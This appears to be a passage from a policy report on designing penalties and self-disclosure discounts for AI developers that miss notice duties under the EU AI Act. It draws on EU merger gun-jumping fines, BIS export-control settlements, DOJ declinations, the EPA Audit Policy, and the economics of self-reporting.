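The Commission does not appear to have imposed another gun-jumping fine since Illumina's, but it is pursuing two cases. The older one concerns the French media group Vivendi's purchase of the publisher Lagardère. Vivendi notified the deal in October 2022, and the Commission approved it in June 2023 on condition that Vivendi sold some businesses. According to the European Commission's *Commission sends Statement of Objections to Vivendi*, the Commission formally accused Vivendi in July 2025 of breaking the duties to notify and to wait, and of breaching the conditions of the approval. Euronext's *Vivendi hit additional EU antitrust charges over Lagardere deal* (2026) reports that the Commission has since added significant new evidence. Vivendi risks a fine of up to 10% of its turnover.

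In the Vivendi case, Vivendi and Lagardère challenged the Commission's demands for documents in court. The General Court dismissed their actions on 3 June 2026 and confirmed that the Commission can ask for a very wide range of material (Paul, Weiss, *EU General Court confirms antitrust information gathering powers*, 2026). The AI Office will need internal messages as well as formal records to show that a developer knew it had crossed the compute threshold, and the ruling may help if the developer objects to providing them.

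The second case is at an early stage. McGuireWoods (2026) reports that on 10 July 2026 the Commission announced an investigation into whether the furniture retailer XXXLutz had begun carrying out its purchase of a competitor, Porta, without clearance. The companies had announced the deal 18 months earlier.

In October 2026, the Commission fined the building materials company Kingspan €40 million for misleading it with false information about matters such as bidding data and research during a 2021 merger review, according to The Brussels Times' *EU slaps €40m penalty for false claims in construction sector merger* (2026). The fine came almost four years after the Commission opened its investigation in November 2022. Altice's fine came three years after the Commission's first questions, and the appeals took another five and a half years.

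That pace would be a serious weakness in regulating AI models, since a developer may have replaced a model several times within four years. The fine could still take away the profit if the regulator added interest, but the regulator would have lost its chance to examine the model while people were using it.

### What follows for the EU AI Act

Illumina's breach could not happen under the AI Act, which has no waiting period. The Act therefore has to deter only failure to notify, and it caps fines at 3% of turnover, compared with 10% in merger law. With a 3% cap, the example developer profits from not notifying if the chance of a penalty is below 50%. With a 10% cap, it would profit only if the chance were below 15%. Both figures assume that the Commission imposes the maximum fine, but its fines on Altice were a small fraction of the maximum.

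The Altice judgment also raises the question of whether a missed AI notice is a momentary breach or a lasting one. The duty to notify a model is a duty to act, like the duty in Article 4(1), which suggests that the breach is complete when the two-week deadline passes. The Commission would then have little reason to fine a developer more for being 500 days late than for being one day late. As with any flat fine, a developer that had missed the deadline would have less reason to file at all.

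There is a good argument for treating an AI developer's failure to notify as a continuing breach. Once companies have carried out a merger, they can no longer give notice beforehand, but a late notice about an AI model still serves part of its purpose because the AI Office can begin to supervise a model that is on the market. Until the notice arrives, the office lacks information that the law entitles it to. No court has ruled on this, and legislators could settle it by stating that the duty continues until the developer notifies.

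If a developer fails to notify and also skips its risk assessment, the Commission may be able to fine it separately for each breach, since the two duties have different purposes, as the two merger duties do. Judging by *Altice*, the Commission would have to explain why if it made the two fines equal. It is unclear whether each breach of the AI Act would have its own 3% ceiling.

Illumina's case suggests that the Commission should be careful about which developers it fines first. The 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself, so it has a stronger legal basis than the guidance that failed in court in 2024. But Article 52 does not mention the start of training, so a fine for failing to notify when training begins would rest partly on the Commission's own guidance. A safer first case would involve a developer that had told the Commission nothing about a finished model that was far above the threshold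 and already on sale.

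## What happens to exporters who report their own violations?

When a company reports its own violation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, halves the maximum starting figure for the penalty. Since September 2024, it has also treated a deliberate decision not to report as a reason to raise the penalty. American merger agencies usually forgive a company's first honest mistake, but unlike BIS, they have no formula for doing so.

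Export controls prohibit companies from sending certain goods, software and technology abroad without a licence. They also cover some products made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Companies may need a licence to sell even ordinary goods to these organisations. An illegal sale through a foreign distributor, like an unreported training run, is hard to detect from outside, so BIS relies partly on companies to report their own violations.

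### How BIS sets a penalty

For each violation, BIS can charge up to a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum was $364,992 in 2024, according to BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), the rule that rewrote the penalty system that September. The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026) puts it at about $374,000 now, so it sets the maximum only for transactions worth less than about $187,000.

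BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766* explains how the agency settles cases. The agency first sets a base penalty, which depends on whether the company reported its own violation and whether the case is "egregious", meaning particularly serious. The head of BIS's enforcement office decides whether a case is egregious, based mainly on whether the company broke the law wilfully or recklessly, how much its managers knew, and how much the violation harmed the aims of the controls.

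| | Ordinary case, self-disclosed | Ordinary case, not disclosed | Egregious case, self-disclosed | Egregious case, not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest base penalty | Half the transaction value | The transaction value | Half the legal maximum | The legal maximum |
| Shipment worth $50,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $187,000 | $374,000 |
| Shipment worth $10 million | $5 million | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |

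For the $10 million shipment, a company that reports an egregious violation faces the same highest base penalty as one that BIS catches in an ordinary violation. For the $50,000 shipment, an egregious violation multiplies the highest base penalty by about 7.5, while not reporting only doubles it.

BIS then raises or lowers the base penalty based on the facts of the case, but never above the legal maximum. It may lower the penalty if the company fixed its compliance programme, cooperated unusually well, or would probably have got a licence if it had applied. An AI regulator could likewise reduce the penalty for a late notice if the model would have passed its review unchanged.

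Before September 2024, the base penalty in an ordinary case was capped at $125,000 per violation for a company that reported itself and $250,000 for one that did not. In BIS's example of a self-reported $100 million transaction, the old limit was $125,000, or 0.125% of the transaction's value, and the new limit is $50 million. Matthew Axelrod, then the head of enforcement, said it made no sense for the limit to stay the same even for a billion-dollar transaction, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Codifies VSD Policies, Removes Caps on Non-Egregious Base Export Penalties*.

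Removing the limits also increased the benefit of disclosure. Reporting the $100 million transaction used to lower the highest base penalty by $125,000, and now lowers it by $50 million. When a law sets a low maximum fine, as the American state laws on AI do, the regulator can offer a company little in return for reporting its own violation.

The same rule removed the percentage reductions that the old guidelines listed for some mitigating facts, such as up to 25% off for a first violation. BIS made this change because companies had come to expect the reductions even when other facts counted against the company. BIS can now fit the penalty more closely to the case, but a company deciding whether to come forward can no longer work out how much it would save.

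### How a company comes forward

BIS has a quick procedure for minor or technical violations, such as small errors in export paperwork, records lost in a flood, or a company citing one licence exception when another would have covered the shipment. The company sends a short account and can combine a quarter's violations in one submission. According to BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, the agency replies within 60 days with either a warning letter or a letter saying it will take no action. If BIS suspects the company has left out something serious, it can demand a full account.

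For a significant violation, the company sends a brief notice as soon as possible and then has 180 days to complete a full account with supporting documents. BIS treats any other violations the company finds during those 180 days as if they had been reported on the first day. The company can therefore report before it finishes investigating, without losing credit for what it finds later. BIS recommends checking the previous five years of exports and gives no credit for violations the company leaves out. A company official must certify that the account is true, and a false statement is a further violation.

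An AI law could copy this arrangement. A developer that discovered it had missed a notice could send the regulator the model's name and an estimate of its training compute that day, then send the test results and an explanation later.

BIS has no deadline for deciding a significant case. The engineering company Exyte made its last illegal transfer in March 2022 and settled almost four years later.

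### When silence counts against the company

Exporters have no general duty to report their own violations, and BIS does not treat failure to report as a separate offence unless another rule requires a report. Before 2023, a company that found a serious violation and did not report it lost only the penalty reduction for disclosure. In 2023, BIS announced that it would also count a deliberate decision not to disclose as an aggravating factor, and it added this policy to the regulations in 2024. The policy covers only significant violations, meaning those with at least one aggravating factor, such as recklessness or harm to national security.

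BIS argues that a company's silence about a violation can add to the harm because the government can't limit damage it doesn't know about. That silence may now lead BIS to bring charges in a case that would otherwise have ended with a warning letter. The law firm Steptoe adds that silence affects how BIS judges the company's commitment to compliance.

If BIS treated the $10 million shipment as an ordinary case and charged the highest base penalty, a company that reported the violation would pay $5 million, and one that BIS caught would pay $10 million. A company that cares only about the average cost would therefore report only if its chance of being caught was above 50%. If BIS raised the penalty for deliberate silence to the legal maximum of $20 million, that threshold would fall to 25%.

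This policy has a gap because a company can decide to hide a violation only if it has found one, so it might avoid checking its old shipments. Other parts of the guidelines discourage this. BIS can raise the penalty if managers had reason to know about the violation, and it gives credit for a compliance programme that finds problems. AI developers are less able to avoid knowing about a violation, because they plan the computing for a frontier training run in advance.

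### Penalties with and without self-disclosure

The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke describes two penalties from late 2024 against companies that reported their own violations. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries had made 74 shipments of wafers to a Chinese company on the Entity List, and Integra Technologies had sold transistors and related products to Russian buyers. Exyte and the German manufacturer Bosch also reported their violations, and BIS penalised both in 2026. The chip-equipment maker Applied Materials appears not to have reported itself.

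| Company | Self-disclosed | Value of transactions | Penalty | Penalty as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries (October 2024) | Yes | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 3% |
| Integra (December 2024) | Yes | $6.67 million | $3.3 million | 49% |
| Exyte (January 2026) | Yes | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 53% |
| Bosch (June 2026) | Yes | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |
| Applied Materials (February 2026) | Apparently not | $126 million | $252.5 million | 200% |

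BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* records that Exyte investigated the transfers and reported them voluntarily. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* mentions no self-disclosure and quotes internal documents that the company handed over during BIS's investigation.

The table omits the largest BIS penalty, the $300 million that Seagate Technology paid in 2023 for shipping hard drives. Manufacturing Dive, which reported the penalty, doesn't give the value of the sales or say whether Seagate reported the violations itself.

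Three of the four companies that reported themselves paid about half the value of their transactions, while Applied Materials paid about twice the value of its transactions. Disclosure probably accounts for only about a third of that gap. Under the guidelines, the highest base penalty for a company that does not come forward is 100% of the transaction value in an ordinary case and 200% in an egregious one. If BIS had caught Bosch and judged the case ordinary, the highest base penalty would have been $72 million. By that measure, disclosure saved Bosch about $36 million, rather than the $108 million that a comparison with Applied Materials would suggest.

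The pattern would have put GlobalFoundries' penalty at half the value of its shipments, or about $8.6 million, but it paid 6% of that, or 3% of the full value. The old limits do not explain the difference, because its shipments averaged about $231,000 and half of that is less than $125,000. Another company that came forward and had sold to buyers on the same list paid 53% of the value, so BIS evidently has wide discretion. A company that expects to pay 3% has a much stronger reason to report than one that expects to pay 53%.

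### Bosch, Applied Materials and Exyte

Two German subsidiaries of Bosch sold sensors and software to the Chinese technology company Huawei between 2020 and 2024. Bosch made the products outside the United States, but US export rules covered them because of the technology used to make them. *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bosch had only two people on its US export-control team at the time. Other companies had asked whether the rule applied, and one of them mentioned Seagate's well-known $300 million penalty. Bosch's staff overlooked these warnings, so the penalty against Seagate did not prevent the violations.

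Bosch is also the only case in the table with a figure for the gain. Its profit before tax on the sales was about $11.4 million, or 16% of their value, so the $36 million penalty was about three times the profit. Under the formula F > G / p, the expected fine exceeds the profit if the detection probability p is above about 32%. If BIS had caught Bosch and charged the full $72 million, a probability of 16% would have been enough. Penalties based on the value of sales can therefore deter quite well when profit margins are thin. Software usually has much wider margins, so the same percentage of sales would take a smaller share of an AI developer's gain.

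In September 2020, BIS told Applied Materials by letter that it needed a licence to send certain equipment to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The company applied for licences, but also moved the final assembly of its machines to South Korea and shipped them to SMIC from there without licences. Its trade staff reasoned that the machines became foreign products if workers in South Korea "substantially transformed" them. That test comes from customs law and does not appear in the export rules.

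In its order, BIS describes this as a misunderstanding but also gives evidence of commercial pressure. Without sales of these machines to SMIC, Applied Materials would have lost $112 million to $150 million in revenue a year. After the letter, one manager told staff that they needed to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea. BIS (2026) states that the penalty was the maximum the law allows and that the staff responsible no longer work for the company.

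Exyte's subsidiary in China arranged for local distributors to supply flowmeters, pressure gauges and similar parts to a SMIC factory in Beijing. All were EAR99 items, ordinary goods that BIS doesn't name on its control list. The subsidiary knew who would use the parts but did not realise that American rules could apply to a sale within China.

Lawyers disagree about how much Exyte gained by coming forward. Edwards (2026), in *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*, compares its $1.5 million penalty with a legal maximum of more than $5 million and concludes that disclosure helped. Troutman Pepper Locke stresses that BIS fined Exyte more than half the value of the goods even though the goods were ordinary, the distributors were remote from Exyte, and the company had reported itself. The maximum is a poor comparison because BIS would probably not have imposed it for an honest mistake about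 ordinary goods. The highest base penalty in an ordinary case without disclosure would have been $2.85 million, so disclosure probably saved Exyte closer to $1.35 million.

In the settlement, BIS also agreed not to bring any further case over the transactions in its charges or those Exyte had described in its disclosure.

### The Justice Department's policy

A company that wilfully breaks export rules can also face criminal charges. The Justice Department's National Security Division handles these cases and has had a policy on self-disclosure since 2016. Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van (2026), in *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*, explain that each revision made the policy more lenient, but it stayed stricter than other divisions' policies. Under the 2024 version, a company that reported itself, cooperated and fixed the problem could normally expect a non-prosecution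 agreement, in which prosecutors agree not to bring charges if the company meets certain conditions. Other divisions normally offered a declination, which is a decision not to prosecute.

The division publicly resolved only four cases under its policy in ten years:

- The software company SAP got a non-prosecution agreement in 2021, after making several million dollars in profit from supplying Iran.
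- MilliporeSigma, a biochemical company, got a declination in 2024.
- Universities Space Research Association, a non-profit, got a declination in 2025.
- The investment firm White Deer got a declination in 2025 for violations by Unicat, a company it had recently bought. Unicat, which had sold chemical catalysts to Iran, Venezuela and Cuba, got a non-prosecution agreement.

Fagell and colleagues regard MilliporeSigma and the space research group as victims of fraud by their own employees, since neither gained from the violations. So in ten years, no company that had itself made illegal sales for profit got a declination under this policy.

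On 10 March 2026 the Justice Department replaced its divisions' separate policies with one for nearly all corporate crime. Under the new policy, the department will decline to prosecute a company that reports itself, cooperates fully and repairs the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. In April, Fagell and colleagues warned that companies might not come forward until the National Security Division had declined to prosecute an ordinary commercial case, which it could not do until a company came forward.

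The department declined to prosecute Bosch two months later. It found that the violations were not wilful and that Bosch had cooperated, disciplined staff and added 66 people to its trade compliance teams. In return, Bosch had to give up its $11.4 million profit, part of which counts towards the BIS penalty.

Extreme Networks, which makes networking equipment, came forward too late to get the same result. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) describes how Extreme's Russian subsidiary had supplied a weapons manufacturer. A whistleblower alerted Extreme in April 2022, and the company was still investigating when a journalist contacted it that October. It reported the sales a few days before the article appeared. Prosecutors decided the disclosure was not timely, but gave the company credit for its earlier investigation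 and offered it a non-prosecution agreement in October 2026.

Extreme Networks paid about $976,000 to the Justice Department and $1.53 million to the Treasury, which enforces sanctions. The total was at least five times its revenue from the sales. Bosch's disclosure, by contrast, qualified even though its internal investigation was still under way. Both outcomes favor companies that report early with incomplete facts over those that wait until they are sure.

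It is hard to measure how much disclosure helps a company avoid prosecution, because Applied Materials avoided it too. The company received grand jury subpoenas (Arnold & Porter, *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials*, 2026), but the Justice Department closed its investigation without action, according to Applied Materials (2026). Prosecutors may have had too little evidence of intent. Still, a company could conclude from these cases that disclosure lowers the BIS penalty more reliably than it lowers the risk of criminal charges.

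Companies also have to choose where to report. Rosenbaum and colleagues explain that the Justice Department generally gives no credit for a disclosure made only to BIS, although prosecutors can make an exception. An AI developer could face the same difficulty if it reported a missed notice to one authority and the report became evidence for another, such as a state attorney general. Legislators could avoid this by making one report earn credit with every authority that can penalise the same omission.

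### Disclosures that end without a penalty

Most companies that report their own violations aren't penalized, so they don't appear in a table like the one above. According to BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure Cases*, 97% of the disclosures that the agency received and resolved in fiscal year 2005 ended without a penalty. BIS found no violation in 55% of them and sent a warning letter in 42%. In 2006 none led to a penalty. BIS found no violation in 52% and sent a warning in 48%.

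The 2005 figures somewhat overstate how lenient BIS was, because more than half of those companies had done nothing wrong. The 3% of all disclosures that ended some other way were one in fifteen of the 45% that involved a violation, which is still a small risk. If every company in that 3% had paid half the value of its transactions, the average cost for a company with a violation would have been about 3% of the value.

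These figures are twenty years old, and both the rules and the controlled goods have changed since. However, Troutman Pepper Locke reports that BIS officials have continued to describe penalties after a disclosure as unusual. The four companies in the table are therefore exceptions, and all of them had sold semiconductor-related goods to restricted buyers in China or Russia. A developer that looked only at published penalties would greatly overestimate the penalty to expect after disclosing a violation.

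The companies that did not come forward are also a selected group. Some were never caught and paid nothing. Others may have received only a warning letter, since the guidelines allow BIS to close a case that way for an isolated good-faith mistake, even one it found itself. BIS's figures for 2005 and 2006 don't show how often this happened, so they can't be used to estimate how much disclosure reduces the chance of a penalty, as opposed to its size.

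BIS pursues small sellers that stay silent. Arnold & Porter (2026) describes a case against Coastal, a Californian maker of cleaning brushes for chip factories, involving $400,088 in sales to SMIC companies through distributors. Kharon, a research firm, reports that a senior executive responded after BIS inquired, which suggests that Coastal had not come forward first.

The two groups' violations also differ in seriousness. Exyte and Applied Materials both supplied SMIC, but Applied Materials sold it chipmaking machines worth 44 times as much as Exyte's gauges and meters. BIS had sent Applied Materials a letter about SMIC, too. Applied Materials would probably have paid far more than Exyte even if it had reported itself. Companies that know they have broken the law badly also have more reason to stay silent, so penalties for undisclosed violations would be higher on average even if BIS gave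 no discount for disclosure.

### Did the new policy bring more companies forward?

In the twelve months after BIS announced its policy changes, the number of significant disclosures it received rose by nearly 30% from the previous twelve months, and the number of industry tips that led to usable leads rose by nearly 20%, according to BIS's *Commerce Implements Regulatory Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024). Axelrod took this as evidence that the policies were working.

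The increase is encouraging but hard to interpret. BIS announced the changes in three memos between June 2022 and January 2024, and it gives percentages without the underlying numbers. An increase from 50 disclosures to 65 could easily be chance, while one from 500 to 650 probably would not be. The United States also greatly expanded its controls on Russia and on advanced chips for China in 2022, so companies had more rules to follow and more violations to report.

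Even if the policies caused the increase, the figures do not show which one did. BIS made minor violations easier to report at about the same time as it threatened companies that hid serious ones. The threat seems the more likely cause of a rise in significant disclosures, since the quick procedure is only for minor violations. But the memos also drew attention to self-disclosure in general, and lawyers may have advised more clients to consider it.

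The comparison does not cover the penalties of 2026. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm that advises exporters, warns that companies may prefer to deal with violations internally if the government becomes more aggressive towards those that report themselves. Nobody has yet shown that disclosures have fallen, but the prediction follows from the incentives. A company that expects to pay 53% of the transaction value after reporting an honest mistake has less reason to report than one that expects a warning letter.

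Other changes make it riskier not to report a violation. BIS's total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Torres Trade Law. In testimony to Congress, the Commerce Department (2026) cited a request to increase export enforcement funding by 123%. Alvarez & Marsal report that BIS also wants to extend the time limit for bringing a case from five years to ten, which would give it longer to find violations that a company has hidden.

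Whether these changes lead to more disclosures depends on how often BIS catches companies that don't report their violations. Troutman Pepper Locke says the agency has lost nearly all of its most experienced senior staff over the past year. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that government training for exporters has slowed as penalties have risen, so more companies may break the rules without knowing it. If BIS fines more of the companies that come forward without catching more of those that don't, companies will have less reason to disclose.

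An AI regulator would have the same problem on a smaller scale, since only a few companies train frontier models. Each would study how the regulator treated the first developer to admit a late notice. If the regulator imposed a large public fine on that developer but sent later ones private warning letters, the other companies would see only the fine. The regulator could publish a yearly count of late notices and how each case ended, without naming the companies it let off.

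## How much should coming forward late reduce the penalty?

Under a flat fine, a developer that has missed the deadline does better to stay silent than to file late. A discount for coming forward can make filing late the better choice.

Once the deadline has passed, the regulator can influence only whether an AI developer files late or not at all, which is a reason to reduce the penalty for filing late. The discount can still look like a reward for breaking the rule, because a late filer is only doing what the law already required, whereas exporters who report themselves give the government information it could not otherwise expect.

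### The smallest discount that works

The standard analysis comes from Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their model, someone who has broken a rule can admit it and pay a fixed sum, r. Someone who says nothing pays a larger fine, F, but only with probability p. An offender who cares only about the average cost will therefore come forward if

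r ≤ pF.

The discount, F − r, must then be at least a fraction 1 − p of the fine, F.

With p at 40% and a fine of $375 million, silence costs the example developer $150 million on average, so it needs a discount of at least 60% to come forward. The 50% discount that BIS gives exporters on its base penalty would leave the developer paying $187.5 million, which is $37.5 million more than the average cost of silence, so it would not file.

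A discount of 1 − p, where p is the chance of being caught, leaves deterrence unchanged, because a developer considering skipping notice expects to pay $150 million whether or not it later confesses. The regulator also saves the cost of finding the companies that confess, though it has to collect payments from some it would never have caught. If finding and proving a case costs $5 million and collecting a payment costs $500,000, the average saving is 0.4 × $5 million − 0.6 × $500,000 = $1.7 million for each developer that broke the rule. Because there are so few frontier developers, this saving matters less than learning that the model exists.

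The p in this formula is the developer's own estimate, which the regulator can't see. A developer that thinks it has hidden its training run well needs a bigger discount:

| Chance of a fine, as the developer sees it | Most it would pay to come forward | Smallest discount on $375 million | Result after its $150 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $75 million | 80% | $75 million ahead |
| 40% | $150 million | 60% | Breaks even |
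| 60% | $225 million | 40% | $75 million behind |
| 80% | $300 million | 20% | $150 million behind |

In the first row the developer profits if it comes forward, and it would profit just as much on average by staying silent. The fine is too small for such a low chance of detection, and changing the discount can't fix that.

Slow enforcement also raises the discount a developer needs to come forward. If the $375 million fine comes three years late, it costs only about $282 million in today's terms. Staying silent then costs $113 million on average, so the discount has to be 70%.

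Lawyers seem to advise companies along the same lines. Steptoe's *Recalibrating the disclosure decision* advises companies considering a report to the US Justice Department to weigh the cost of an investigation, the probability of detection and how fast that probability is changing. Kaplow and Shavell thought that discounts in practice were often too small, even when offenders who stayed silent had a good chance of escaping punishment. They also noted that some offenders underestimate the risk and others do not know they have broken a rule. A bigger discount would not lead the second group to come forward.

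### Making silence more expensive

A legislature can also raise the fine for silence. Hit-and-run laws, which Kaplow and Shavell give as an example, generally make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident. Suppose an AI law doubled the fine to $750 million for a developer that knew it had missed a notice and hid the fact. Silence would then cost $300 million on average, and the developer would come forward for a 50% discount on the ordinary fine. A 25% surcharge would also be enough. It would raise the fine to $468.75 million, and silence would cost $187.5 million on average, the same as coming forward with a 50% discount.

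A surcharge also gives the regulator room for error. Without one, the most that the example developer would pay to come forward is $150 million, which is exactly what it gained by releasing early. A discount of more than 60% would let the developer release without notice, confess afterwards and keep a profit, while a smaller discount would lead it to stay silent. If a surcharge raises the fine for silence to $750 million, any payment between $150 million and $300 million avoids both problems.

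The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps companies from profiting in this way under its Audit Policy, which since 1995 has reduced penalties for those that disclose and correct their own violations. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) explains that the EPA separates the money a company made or saved by breaking the rule from the punitive part of the penalty. A company that meets nine conditions pays none of the punitive part but still owes the money it gained.

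The example developer's $375 million fine is its $150 million gain plus $225 million. If the regulator waives the $225 million, the discount is 60%, which equals 1 − p. This holds whenever the regulator has set the fine at F = G / p, because the gain is then p × F and the rest is (1 − p) × F. A regulator can therefore give the right discount by waiving everything above the gain, without calculating the percentage.

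The EPA waives only 75% of the punitive part of the penalty if the company found the violation by chance rather than through a system for checking. Under that rule, the example developer would owe $206.25 million if it came forward, and without a surcharge it would stay silent.

The legal maximum can be too low for any discount to work. Under the EU's 3% cap, the example developer would pay at most $120 million on average for staying silent. The penalty for late notice would have to be below that to persuade it to come forward, but at least $150 million to take away its gain.

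### Notices that arrive before the release

Kaplow and Shavell's basic model assumes the harm is already done. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) adds the possibility of cleanup. A company that reports a spill cleans it up, while one that stays silent does so only if the authority catches it. Early reports are therefore worth more than the investigation costs they save.

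For an AI model, the equivalent of cleaning up is a review that can still change something. A developer that has missed the deadline but not yet released the model has gained nothing. If it files ten days before the planned release and then waits the full 30 days, it releases 20 days later than planned and gets no head start. The regulator can forgive nearly the whole fine, because each day the developer delays filing also delays the release by a day.

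The longer after release a review happens, the less harm it can prevent. The example developer files 180 days late, which is 150 days after release. If the $50 million of expected harm is spread evenly over the two years that customers use the model, a review at that point could still prevent about $40 million of it. The regulator had a 40% chance of finding the model anyway, so the developer's notice accounts for 60% of that reduction, or about $24 million.

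Innes's argument can justify a payment below pF when harm grows with time, but Stafford points out that a lower payment leads companies to take less care to avoid the violation. If the regulator passed the $24 million on to the example developer, the payment would fall to $126 million, and the developer would end up $24 million better off for skipping the notice. Other developers would then have a reason to do the same. For a model already on sale, the payment should not be less than the developer's gain.

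Stafford also describes a later model by Innes in which offenders can spend money to avoid detection. Offenders who expect to report themselves have no reason to spend it, so the government can rely more on high penalties and less on investigators. A developer that plans to come forward would not pay the high cost of hiding a training run from cloud suppliers and staff.

### Companies that stop checking

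A discount for coming forward late helps only if someone at the company discovers that it failed to notify the regulator. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, warned that heavy penalties on a company can discourage it from monitoring its own staff, because monitoring produces evidence of the violations it fails to prevent.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that one of its teams will release a model without telling the legal department, and a 40% chance that such a release would lead to a $375 million fine. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.4 × $375 million = $15 million. Internal audits would reduce the 10% to 6%, but they would also leave records and witnesses that raise the chance of a fine to 80%. The expected penalty would then be 0.06 × 0.8 × $375 million = $18 million. The audits would prevent four in ten violations but raise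 the expected penalty by $3 million, and the company would also have to pay for the audits.

With a 60% discount for coming forward, the company that audits can report what it finds and pay $150 million. Its expected penalty falls to $9 million, so audits save it $6 million.

The 1 − p rule can lead a regulator to set too small a discount here. An audited company faces an 80% chance of a fine, so a 20% discount would be enough to make it report. But it would then pay $300 million each time it reported, its expected penalty would still be $18 million, and it would do better not to audit at all. Audits save the company money only if the payment is below $250 million, a discount of more than a third. The regulator should therefore base the discount on the lower detection probability for companies that don't audit.

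The law professors Hamdani and Klement similarly argue that very harsh penalties on a whole professional firm might discourage monitoring. The usual response is to give credit for monitoring as well as for reporting. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compares strict liability, under which a company answers for whatever its employees do, with rules that reduce liability for companies that run compliance programmes or report wrongdoing. The EPA's two rates work this way, with the full waiver available only to companies that found the violation through systematic checks. The EPA also promises not to ask for audit reports routinely, which makes it safer for companies to write them.

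Credit for monitoring should be added to credit for reporting, because a company's compliance programme can exist mainly on paper. Arlen opposes a rule that would excuse companies for having a programme, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*.

### Evidence from the EPA's Audit Policy

Toffel and Short (2008) report in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the Audit Policy between 1997 and 2003. Researchers have studied which facilities come forward and how they behave afterwards.

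Fear of getting caught seems to be a major reason for disclosing. *Coerced Confessions* (Toffel 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves after an inspection or an enforcement action, or when the EPA had singled them out for extra scrutiny. Stafford found that hazardous waste sites were more likely to disclose if they were inspected frequently. Both results fit the formula, since a higher p makes the same discount more attractive.

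*Corporate self policing and the environment*, however, found no evidence that inspections led companies to disclose more violations. It compared 551 companies that had disclosed violations between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that regulators had caught. But regulators often catch companies by inspecting them, so the second group had probably had more inspections than ordinary companies, which would hide much of any effect inspections had on disclosure.

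To see whether disclosure led to better behaviour, Toffel and Short matched 688 facilities that had disclosed with about 19,300 that had not. The matched facilities were in the same industry and had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before the disclosure. Accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as from ruptured tanks, fell by 20% at the facilities that had disclosed, relative to the others. Inspections of those facilities fell by 17%.

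These gains came from facilities with clean records, where accidental releases and inspections each fell by 23%. Facilities with a recent citation showed no clear change in either. The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), also reports that compliance improved among facilities that disclosed, and concludes that regulators were right to inspect them less.

The matching makes this good evidence that disclosure goes together with better behaviour, but it doesn't show that the discount caused the improvement. A new, more careful manager might have both disclosed a facility's violations and reduced its accidents. Facilities also count their own accidental releases. The comparison can't show whether the discount made other companies more willing to break the rules, which is the main worry about a generous discount.

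More than 90% of the violations that companies disclosed in cases from 1994 to 1999 were failures of reporting or record-keeping, according to a study by Pfaff and Sanchirico that Stafford cites. One explanation is that companies still owe whatever they gained from a violation, so the waiver is worth most when they gained very little. A missed AI notice is also a paperwork violation, but a developer can gain $150 million from it. AI developers may therefore be much less willing to come forward than the EPA's figures suggest.

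Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest that companies might disclose minor violations as "red herrings" to deter inspectors. Stafford's results make this plausible, because sites that disclosed were less likely to be inspected afterwards, and sites with poor records benefited most. Toffel and Short found the opposite pattern, in which only facilities with clean records got fewer inspections. Stafford studied hazardous waste law and Toffel and Short studied clean air law, and inspectors may not treat disclosures alike. One inspector told Toffel and Short that a disclosure would make her less suspicious of a company, and another said it would make him more suspicious.

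### Preventing abuse of the discount

The most damaging abuse is to wait for a warning before confessing. Suppose the example developer stays silent but always learns, perhaps from a journalist's call, that the regulator is about to catch it, in time to confess and pay $150 million. It then pays only in the 40% of cases in which the regulator would have caught it, so it pays $60 million on average and keeps $90 million of its gain.

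The EPA gives no discount for a disclosure made after it has announced an inspection. Kaplow and Shavell support a more gradual rule, in which the reduction shrinks as the regulator's evidence grows. If the regulator already has a 90% chance of proving its case, a 10% discount is enough to get a confession and save the regulator some work. An AI law could end the main discount when the regulator first asks about the model, or when the company learns that someone else has reported it, and offer 10% after that.

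The second date is hard to prove. American prosecutors want the full facts as well as an early report, but they haven't clearly defined a timely disclosure, as lawyers complained in a 2026 article by Corporate Compliance Insights. Like Bosch, the company Balt earned favourable treatment by reporting before it had finished its internal investigation, according to another article from the same publication. If regulators accepted a short first notice, as BIS does, AI developers could do the same more easily.

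A developer may also delay because the discount will still be there next month. The discount should therefore shrink with time, but it must not shrink so far that silence becomes cheaper. Take the $750 million fine for deliberate silence, and suppose the law sets the discount at 80% on release day and lowers it by one percentage point a week for 15 weeks:

| When the developer files | Discount | Payment |
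|---|---|---|
| Before release, then waits 30 days | Nearly all | Close to zero |
| On release day | 80% | $150 million |
| 5 weeks after release | 75% | $187.5 million |
| 10 weeks after release | 70% | $225 million |
| 15 weeks after release, or later | 65% | $262.5 million |
| Never | None | $300 million on average |

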